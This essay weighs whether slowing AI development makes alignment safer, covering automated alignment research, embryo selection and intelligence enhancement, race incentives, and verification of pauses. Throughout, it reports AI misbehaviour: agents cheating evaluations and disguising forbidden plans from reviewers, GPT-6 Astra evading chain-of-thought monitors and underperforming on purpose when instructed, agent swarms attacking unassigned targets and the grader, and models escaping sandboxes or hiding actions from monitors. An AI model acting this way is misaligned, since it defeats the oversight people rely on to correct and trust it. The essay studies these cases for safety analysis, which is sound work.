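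Another experiment came closer to the case that matters, in which a model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, while the released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

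AI can now do in hours some repair work that would take people much longer, which is evidence that part of safety research can keep pace with capability. We can infer little about superintelligence from this, because every fault in the study already had a test, and the people who built the tests could tell good behaviour from bad. A superintelligence might have faults that nobody has thought of and do work that nobody can judge. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because serious faults may show up only when a model has worked on its own for days.

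*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating alignment research could increase the risk from AI. Much of this research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if the automated researchers do not intend to deceive anyone, their work could contain systematic errors that look convincing to people and to other agents. Developers would then launch a dangerous system while believing it safe. In the timing models, the planner would launch at the wrong moment because they overestimated how far the risk had fallen.

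In the August study, a monitor found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods broke the rules, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. In a few cases, agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Using teams may make cheating worse, since Anthropic found elsewhere that groups of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

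AI is also much weaker at some other kinds of safety work. In the tests Newsroom America describes, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff did not consider a single one useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. If AI made half of safety research ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Something similar may explain why Anthropic's employees, in informal polls, estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, although METR thinks the company's overall progress only doubled. (METR considers the polls very weak evidence.)

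### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting limits on what it may do. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If flags were a fair measure of danger, one new model would have roughly halved the danger, which would take more than 13 years at a reduction of 5% a year.

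But Astra is also harder to monitor. Before answering, it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which other programs scan for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol did and has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports a score of 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1%. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these tests, and says it found no reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

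This makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it behaved just as badly. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so much of the improvement is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

The loss of monitoring was partly foreseen. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper in mid-2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile". Astra's looped design runs information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before any words appear. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki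 to lead an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

In the timing models, safety work only ever lowers the risk, but Astra shows that a new design can make an existing safety method less useful. Delaying such designs would have preserved the method for longer and given researchers more time to find the replacement that OpenAI now says it needs. This supports slowing capability in particular, since extra years of unrestricted development might make more safety methods less useful.

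Tests can also fail without any change in design. Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also reports that biased reasoning has become less common across its released models, and suspects that newer training environments are the reason. The models thus seem to have improved in a way that Anthropic could measure, while still having a serious fault that its tests missed.

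A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it, so a good score would be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on larger models by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. The precaution is sensible, but it depends on detecting that awareness, which becomes harder if the model's reasoning is unreadable.

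### Newer models or more years?

One objection to delay is that useful safety work requires the latest models. Some faults are absent or trivial in weaker systems, so researchers have nothing to test. Newer models also make better research assistants. For these reasons, Bostrom expects large safety gains once AGI is available. If he is right, months of delay after that point would improve safety much more than years of delay before it.

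Researchers plainly have not yet learned most of what they can from existing models, which weakens the objection. Anthropic's audits missed a severe problem in models it already had, and OpenAI is still looking for ways to inspect Astra without relying on its chain of thought. Researchers could keep studying these models during a pause. The August study also offers some evidence that work on weaker systems carries over, since methods that agents developed on small models kept working on larger ones. But the larger models were only 4.7 times the size, so the result is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any person.

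Advocates of delay reply that some safety research takes calendar time no matter which models exist. Yudkowsky's argument about serial work applies to practical tests as well as mathematics. If a model has to run for a week before a fault appears, and each experiment depends on the last, researchers can complete at most 52 experiments a year.

Outside oversight also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, about as long as AI models' time horizons take to double. If every review takes that long, warnings will keep arriving after companies have built something stronger. METR's access also depends on the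 companies' own policies, and Mother Jones considers the arrangement far less independent than the rules for bank examiners.

More years would help only if people used them to build better institutions, except that slower progress in AI capabilities would make even today's reviews more useful. The systems they describe would be closer to the newest ones. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He writes that the speed of progress matters for safety because it determines how quickly the risks increase.

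Both claims are partly right, and how much a delay reduces the risk depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose only a tenth of the launch risk comes from faults that people can study in existing models, and researchers remove 10% of that part each year. The total risk then falls by 1% a year at first. That initial decline is enough to justify waiting in every row of the table's middle column, but in the last column only if the launch risk is 50%. If half of the risk comes from such faults, the same work reduces the total by 5% a year, which is enough in every case except for someone who counts only people now alive and puts the launch risk at 10%.

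### What would change the estimate

The closest thing to a direct test would be to imitate a pause. A company could set aside one capable model, let researchers work on it for a year or two, and periodically bring in a new team to look for serious faults. If each new team found fewer than the last, and earlier repairs still held, that would be evidence that a pause makes AI safer. If new teams kept finding as many, either the researchers are making slow progress or the model has a very large number of faults.

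Chen and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether work on existing models helps with later ones. Researchers would train a forecaster on the faults of past models and test whether it can predict those of the next generation. Accurate predictions would weaken the objection that people can't do useful work until they have the latest model, while a run of unpredicted faults would strengthen it.

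A clean audit of a real model would also be stronger evidence if auditors had repeatedly found faults deliberately hidden in test models. Another serious fault that passed every check before release would lower the estimate, as would finding a major error in automated research that people had already accepted. Better alignment scores should count for little while monitoring gets worse. They would count for much more if the next models misbehaved less often and OpenAI's monitors also caught misbehavior more reliably when testers told the models to hide it.

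## Can human intelligence and judgement be raised in time?

If intelligence enhancement worked within a few decades, a delay could also make AI safer by letting more capable people do the work, in addition to giving today's researchers more time. The idea of a window of vulnerability assumes, as Yudkowsky did in 1999, that human intelligence can't be enhanced soon.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can already buy. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, and nobody alters its DNA.

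The best-known model of the benefit comes from Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. It implies that choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one raises IQ by about

15 × √(v/2) × e

points. Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The model halves v because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among one couple's children. The factor e is how far the best of the batch stands above its average, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Larger batches help little, since a hundred embryos would give only about 1.6 times the gain from ten. A better score helps more, and estimates differ mainly because they assume different values of v.

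| Estimate | Share of variation the score explains | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 3 points |
| A critic's upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 7 points |
| Branwen's upper limit | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% | 11.5 points |

The bottom row comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed that the IQs of one couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Multiplying that by 1.54 gives 11.5, so the figure is for a score that captures all of this variation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, gives a lower maximum because it counts only common genetic variants.

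Karavani and colleagues instead estimated the gain from using the scores available in 2019. They took a score derived from about 235,000 people, tested it on 919 young Greek men, and simulated embryos from the men's genomes. The gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number in one round of IVF. Their result is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's, which shows what a perfect score could achieve.

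Scores have improved since then. In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics advertised a gain of 14 IQ points, but Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The company claims a gain over the average embryo of about 7 points when choosing from ten embryos and 5 points when choosing from five, roughly double the 2019 figures. It tested its score on about 40,000 siblings.

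There are good reasons to doubt the claim. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a heritability of 14% within families. With that figure in the formula, even a perfect score could add only about 6 points. Nucleus claims to explain 19%, but it adjusted that number upwards to allow for an unreliable test, so the two figures may be closer than they look.

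A score can also seem better than it is because it picks up differences in upbringing. An article from UC Davis notes that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% in a stricter comparison. Comparing siblings avoids much of this problem. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compared siblings in two groups and reported that a new intelligence score mostly reflects direct effects of genes. A commercial product is based on that score, so replication by researchers without a stake in it would be useful.

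Even with an accurate average, parents can predict little about one child. Karavani and colleagues give an example in which the score explains 15% of the variation. A selected child of average parents has an expected IQ of 106, but the 95% range runs from about 88 to 125, and the child has a one-in-four chance of scoring below average. *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the same research group at Carmi Lab, adds that genes for higher IQ also tend to raise the risk of anorexia and autism.

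The effect on research depends on how many parents use the method. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that there were several hundred screened children in 2025, the oldest just over five, and that a full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000. A 7-point gain would make a child of average parents about four times as likely to have an IQ above 145, but among 500 such children, only about three would score that high instead of one. If 1% of all babies gained 7 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 3%.

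### Several generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought that making sperm and eggs from stem cells could permit much larger changes through iterated embryo selection. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. If each round gained the 7 points that Nucleus claims for one, five rounds would gain 35 points in two and a half years. Later rounds would probably gain less, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation.

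The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. To prevent inbreeding, the scientists would need many donors or have to use much of their selection to remove harmful genes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the method "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

Making human eggs and sperm from stem cells is the main technical obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum entry, cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first birth from such cells is 2033. Sam Altman backs Conception, one company working on eggs.

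Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that make sperm or eggs, so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. Children with edited genomes existed by 2019. But because each variant has a small effect on intelligence, a large gain would require many edits. If the average edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, and each edit could damage something else. In the comments on *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, one reader worries that editing the stem cells that produce sperm could cause cancer, because editors would favour cells that multiply faster.

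A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected more generally that evolution should already have made any possible and useful change to the brain, so any change it did not make probably has a drawback. Another reader replied that evolution takes time and may not have finished. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a change that uses more energy might be a net disadvantage for a hunter-gatherer but a net benefit for someone with plenty of food.

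### Changing adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Brain-computer interfaces already relieve Parkinson's disease and let some paralysed people communicate, but Bostrom doubts that implants will make healthy people much cleverer. According to *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on *Superintelligence*, he thinks that surgery carries serious health risks, that implants would struggle to get information into the brain as well as the eyes and ears do, and that the brain's own processing is probably the limit anyway. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain represents ideas differently.

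He expects little from drugs either. According to the notes, Branwen said he would not be surprised if creatine, a common supplement, added 3 IQ points in ordinary people, though this is a guess rather than a trial result.

Better childhood conditions have a stronger record of raising intelligence. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. One commenter estimated that the fall in lead exposure alone raised American scores by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Another estimated the gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 points. These gains reach whole populations but go mostly to children, and rich countries have already had many of them.

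Training people to reason better needs no new technology and can start with adults. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* describes the traditional approach, in which a community practises good habits of thought and passes them on, making people wiser one at a time. The essay credits this approach with some successes, but it is a slow way to change a society.

### Birth dates and AI forecasts

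An enhanced child can't help with alignment until she has grown up and learned the subject. The next table is based on three assumptions: people begin useful research at 25, the first birth from stem-cell sperm or eggs happens on the date Metaculus forecasts, and iterated selection starts in the same year, which is optimistic.

| Group | Born | Begin research |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest screened children | About 2020 | 2045 |
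| Embryos chosen today | 2027 | 2052 |
| First children from stem-cell sperm or eggs | 2033 | 2058 |
| First children after five rounds of iterated selection | 2036 | 2061 |

Whether these dates are too late depends on which AI forecast one accepts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a February 2025 Metaculus median of mid-2030 for the first general AI, which must pass robotics tests and hold a convincing two-hour conversation. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032. If the later forecast is right, children born from embryos chosen this year will be about five when general AI arrives.

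The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expects AGI much later. Its median expert gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expects it in 2050; the median superforecaster says 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job. By these dates, the first screened children would have just started work. But most experts in the institute's biosecurity survey predicted that AI would succeed on the virology test years later than it did, so these AGI dates may also be too late.

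Even under the slow forecast, only the weakest form of enhancement arrives before AGI. Having much more capable people build superintelligence would therefore require stopping AI development first.

### Halting AI until abler people can align it

Yudkowsky wanted enhancement research long before he wanted a ban. In a December 2002 message quoted by a reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. He wrote that nobody would and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computing power kept growing steadily, so he worked on AI instead.

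Yudkowsky and Soares now want their global ban to give humanity time to enhance people who could solve alignment. They argue that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from the failure, so researchers would have to recognise a fatal flaw in a plan before trying it. They doubt that people of present ability can do that reliably.

The proposal requires a halt of several decades. At Ord's background risk of 0.077% a year, humanity has a 97% chance of surviving 40 years. If only survival counts and an immediate launch carries a 50% risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as the enhanced researchers reduce that risk to below about 48%. If an immediate launch carries a 10% risk, they must reduce it to below about 7%. Neither requirement seems unreasonable.

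The answer is very different if only people now alive count. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, launching today at a 50% risk gives the average person 700 more years. Waiting 40 years gives only 540, even if the enhanced researchers remove the danger completely, because so many people die first. His model exaggerates those deaths. At today's actual death rate, the delay would be worthwhile if the risk fell from 50% to below about 35%, though the death rate will rise as people age. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far above 50%. In Bostrom's model, launching today at a 95% risk gives only 70 years, and waiting is better if the risk falls below about 91%.

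One commenter on the overview of enhancement methods thought modest gains might be enough to begin with. If the average person's IQ rose by two standard deviations, many more people could work on enhancement, and each generation could improve the next. That might eventually produce extraordinary researchers, but each generation would add about 25 years to the halt.

One ethical objection is that the children can't consent to the risks of a new procedure. Another is that their parents or governments would have created them partly to do a job. Carmi Lab mentions the unequal opportunities that would follow if only some families could pay, and the fear of a return to eugenics, which led to forced sterilisation and mass murder in the twentieth century. Freedom Bunker reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics and practice committees advised against any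 clinical use of polygenic embryo screening for now. An enhanced child might also refuse the job because she prefers music or finds AI capabilities more interesting than alignment.

Intelligence may also not be what alignment research lacks. More intelligent people would probably make fewer mistakes in long mathematical reasoning, the kind of work Yudkowsky thinks matters most. Their intelligence would help much less with experiments that take a fixed time to run, and it would not enable them to make a rival company use their results. Yudkowsky himself is widely considered intelligent but went six years without revising his plans, which suggests that intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

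Some supporters of enhancement accept part of this point. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a call for funding proposals, includes wisdom, empathy, sanity and the ability to reflect among the qualities to strengthen. It concentrates on IQ because IQ is much easier to measure, and therefore to increase. The danger is that people's IQ will rise without any improvement in their judgement about when to stop.

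### Would cleverer people be more dangerous?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that intelligence enhancement could make humanity's position worse. Savulescu did not oppose enhancement in general, and had argued in 2001 that parents ought to select the best children they can. But he and Persson observed that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups do it. Cleverer people would speed up that progress, and although most of them would be decent, a few exceptions might be enough to do great harm. Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning a stronger sense of justice and concern for others, and that faster science makes matters worse until this is achieved. They thought these traits have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic methods might one day strengthen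 them.

Suppose 1,000 people can make a deadly pathogen, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of releasing it in any year. The yearly risk of a release is about 1%. If enhancement doubles the number of people who can make it, the risk rises to about 2%, unless something also makes each person half as likely to release it.

Moral enhancement would have to reach the few people who might do this, and they are the least likely to volunteer. It would also take at least as long as cognitive enhancement, because nobody has a measure of decency comparable to IQ. Requiring moral enhancement first would delay the arrival of more capable researchers until well after 2060.

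The objection is strongest against enhancing whole populations while dangerous research continues. It has less force against enhancing a few hundred people to work on alignment during a halt, because they would hardly change the pace of biology. But they would have unusual influence over the design of a superintelligence, so their character would matter at least as much as their IQ.

### Sooner, but perhaps safer

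In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to make AI arrive sooner, since cleverer people would be better at every kind of research, but he thinks it would probably still improve humanity's chances. AI developers can make much of their progress by trial and error and with faster hardware, whereas controlling a superintelligence requires foresight, because there may be no chance to recover from the first serious error. Cleverer people should therefore speed up safety work more than they speed up AI. They would also be more likely to notice the danger early.

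Suppose that at today's pace AI will take 20 years and alignment will take 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AI would arrive in 10 years with alignment still half finished, just as before, and the only benefit would be fewer years of exposure to other dangers. If it instead tripled the speed of alignment work and sped up AI by half, both would be ready in a little over 13 years, and humanity would be much safer even though AI came sooner.

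This reverses the usual conflict between speed and safety, but it depends on the ratio between the two effects, which nobody has measured. It would fail if the enhanced people mostly joined AI companies. *Superintelligence 27* gives another reason for hope, which Bostrom raised about uploads, that control is probably easier when the people in charge are closer in ability to the system they control.

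### Machine help for human judgement

AI could improve human decisions without our having to wait for a new generation to grow up, since an adviser or politician can use a new tool the week it appears. But the same systems would also give people more decisions to make.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They calculate that if current trends last until AI contributes as much as people do, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year.

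To show what that would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

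If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think or negotiate any faster. It would be as if technology kept its normal pace and everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, the advisory meeting on the first American Covid vaccine took place nearly a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice.

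MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that this would be worse than ordinary progress. But they argue that humanity cannot just align a superintelligence and leave everything else to it, because some problems will arrive before the superintelligence does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand, such as an agreement to share power while nobody yet knows who will have it. They therefore want people to start building AI tools now for finding out what is true, striking deals and advising decision-makers, and to remove rules that would prevent governments from using them.

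The tools would have to improve judgement almost as fast as AI improves technology. If technology advanced ten times as fast and good advice let officials decide twice as fast, each new development would get a fifth of the attention it gets today. Progress is likely to be fastest in mathematics and computing, where AI can work and check its answers without slow experiments, but political judgements can't be checked in a comparable way.

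The advice would also come from systems whose alignment is in doubt. A biased adviser that officials consult every day could do more harm than no adviser, particularly if it were persuasive. Officials could reduce this danger by starting with questions whose answers they can check later, such as short-range forecasts, and by comparing the answers of models from different companies.

People could keep using existing AI models during a pause on more capable ones. Governments could use that time to learn which kinds of AI advice to trust and to change their procedures before they had to make decisions ten times as fast. That would take years rather than a generation, so even people who expect AGI in the early 2030s would have a use for a short delay.

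## Can anyone set the pace?

Several companies and at least two governments now decide separately how fast to develop advanced AI. One developer with enough money can bring superintelligence forward alone, but even a short delay requires nearly everyone close to building it to slow down.

### Why developers race when they would rather not

Suppose two developers are equally close to superintelligence, and each can go slowly or race. In this invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both go slowly, 25% if one races and 40% if both do. Coming first is worth 100 points to a developer, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If only one races, it always comes first. If both go at the same speed, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 60 points on average if there is no catastrophe.

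| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 54, B 54 | A 15, B 75 |
| **A races** | A 75, B 15 | A 36, B 36 |

Both would rather have 54 points than 36. But if B goes slowly, A can get 75 by racing, and if B races, A gets 36 by racing and only 15 by going slowly. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 36 points each and a 40% risk of catastrophe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

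The outcome depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. In this example, a developer gains by racing against a slow rival only if the risk of doing so is below 46%. Suppose that both developers instead put the risk at 50% with one racer and 60% with two. Racing alone would then be worth 50 points, less than the 54 from a joint slowdown, so neither would want to break one. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would then be worth 24 points and staying slow only 10. Developers who think racing is dangerous enough would therefore keep to a joint slowdown without the threat of punishment, as long as each was sure the other would too.

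Less frightened developers might keep an agreement if cheating were likely to be discovered. Suppose that when one side discovers the other cheating, it starts racing too and quickly catches up. With the numbers in the table, cheating is then worth 75 points if it stays secret and 36 if it is discovered, so keeping the agreement is better once the chance of discovery exceeds about 54%. The agreement could therefore hold even if inspectors missed four in ten cases of cheating, provided that they found the rest early enough for the other side to catch up.

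### How much lead is there to spend?

Bostrom considers pauses on three scales. A leading developer can use its lead to pause, a government can impose a moratorium on companies in its own country, or many countries can agree on a ban.

A pause by the leader can last only as long as its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders stopped and everyone else kept the same pace, anyone could have a model as good as the leaders' current ones after about four months. A six-week pause would take up about a third of that time. The 40-year halt that intelligence enhancement might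 require would be about 120 times as long as the lead.

The real lead could be somewhat longer. Epoch's estimate compares released models, and Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes reports that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones. Trailing developers also learn from the leaders, sometimes by training on the leading models' answers (distillation). If they depend heavily on this, they would slow down when the leaders stopped releasing models.

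Under a national moratorium, American companies wouldn't have to worry about one another, so the country's lead over China would limit how long they could slow down, rather than each company's lead over its rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. By his figures, a delay that long would erase the American lead and perhaps put China ahead, unless China slowed down too. He wants to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing distillation and model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

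An international ban would not depend on anyone's lead, but it would depend on countries trusting each other or being able to check.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They include the overhang, the danger of a permanent ban, and several that concern who controls the pace.

Under a moratorium, work might continue in another country or in secret, perhaps under less scrupulous people. The moratorium might also exempt national security, which would push AI from civilian companies into the military. Bostrom expects this to bring more destructive uses and less democratic oversight, and possibly less competent work on alignment. I think the exemption is the most likely of these failures, because a government afraid of falling behind would have a strong reason to include it.

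Badly designed rules could produce paperwork that doesn't reduce risk and crowds out work that would. The blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but has a similar worry. He does not see how to specify a report that an unwilling company could not game.

An international ban has its own dangers. Some countries might cheat, and accusations of cheating might escalate into conflict. Enforcing the ban might also require controls strong enough to make the world more totalitarian.

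Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, but events have begun to test two of the fears he lists. The first is that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning will be discredited. Campaigners called for a pause in 2023 and companies carried on, yet in 2026 the heads of those companies were asking for slower progress, so any loss of credibility did not last. The second is that such calls will sharpen competition between countries, and the evidence supports this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's *Global Times* as calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony.

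Advocates of a pause can answer that most of these objections apply to a partial or badly written one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns a race. Thezvi assumes it refers to America stopping alone, and thinks the American lead is large enough to make even that manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, the dispute is again about how dangerous AI is and what people lose by waiting, rather than about China.

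### Checking that others have stopped

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might be able to design its own successors before most institutions are prepared. The company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, the company gave few details but said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down.

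Proposals for verifying a halt concentrate on hardware, because inspectors cannot count ideas or copies of a program the way they count missiles. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which few factories can make, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory, so that inspectors checking that data centres are idle could also tell whether any chips were missing. Buterin's proposal for chips that stop working without international authorisation would reduce the need for visits. The Business Times reports that Congress is considering closer tracking of the AI chips that Nvidia sells abroad. The purpose is to enforce export controls, but the same records could help to verify a halt.

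A complete halt would be easier to verify than a slowdown. Outsiders could notice that an idle data centre was using little power, but they would struggle to tell whether a busy one was serving customers or training a new model. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would need to see what a company's computers were doing. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, with much the same access as employees. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. However, thezvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments would be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country.

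Hardware checks would also weaken with time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 12,500 in two years. A treaty would have to keep lowering the number of chips that counts as dangerous, or also restrict research into algorithms, which is much harder to inspect.

Some people doubt that Anthropic was serious about its suggestion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, thinks it is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to stop. Both may be right about the motive, but a pause that inspectors could verify would bind Anthropic too.

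### From "no time to lose" to slowing down

Amodei's position changed during 2026. On 26 January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Haggstrom attacked both this essay and Bostrom's timing paper as accelerationist. Much of the essay is about danger, with chapters on misalignment, misuse and concentrated power, and it describes a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Haggstrom praised Amodei for speaking so openly about risk, but objected that the essay treats pushing ahead with AI as the only option. He found its last paragraph, which ends "We have no time to lose", the most appalling part.

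In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The developers in the payoff table behave the same way when each expects the other to race.

By September Amodei was writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

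He now thinks going slower is worth losing some of the lead, a view he gave no sign of in the passages Haggstrom quotes. But he still rejects a halt, saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The September essay also states that society must have a say and needs time to deliberate, but this falls short of the majority consent Haggstrom demands.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

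After the Hugging Face attack, others asked for a slower pace before Amodei did. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that on 29 July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", senior staff at several companies urged the American government to slow development so that safety could catch up.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. At about the same time, Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training.

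OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after repairs. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

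At the end of September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model.

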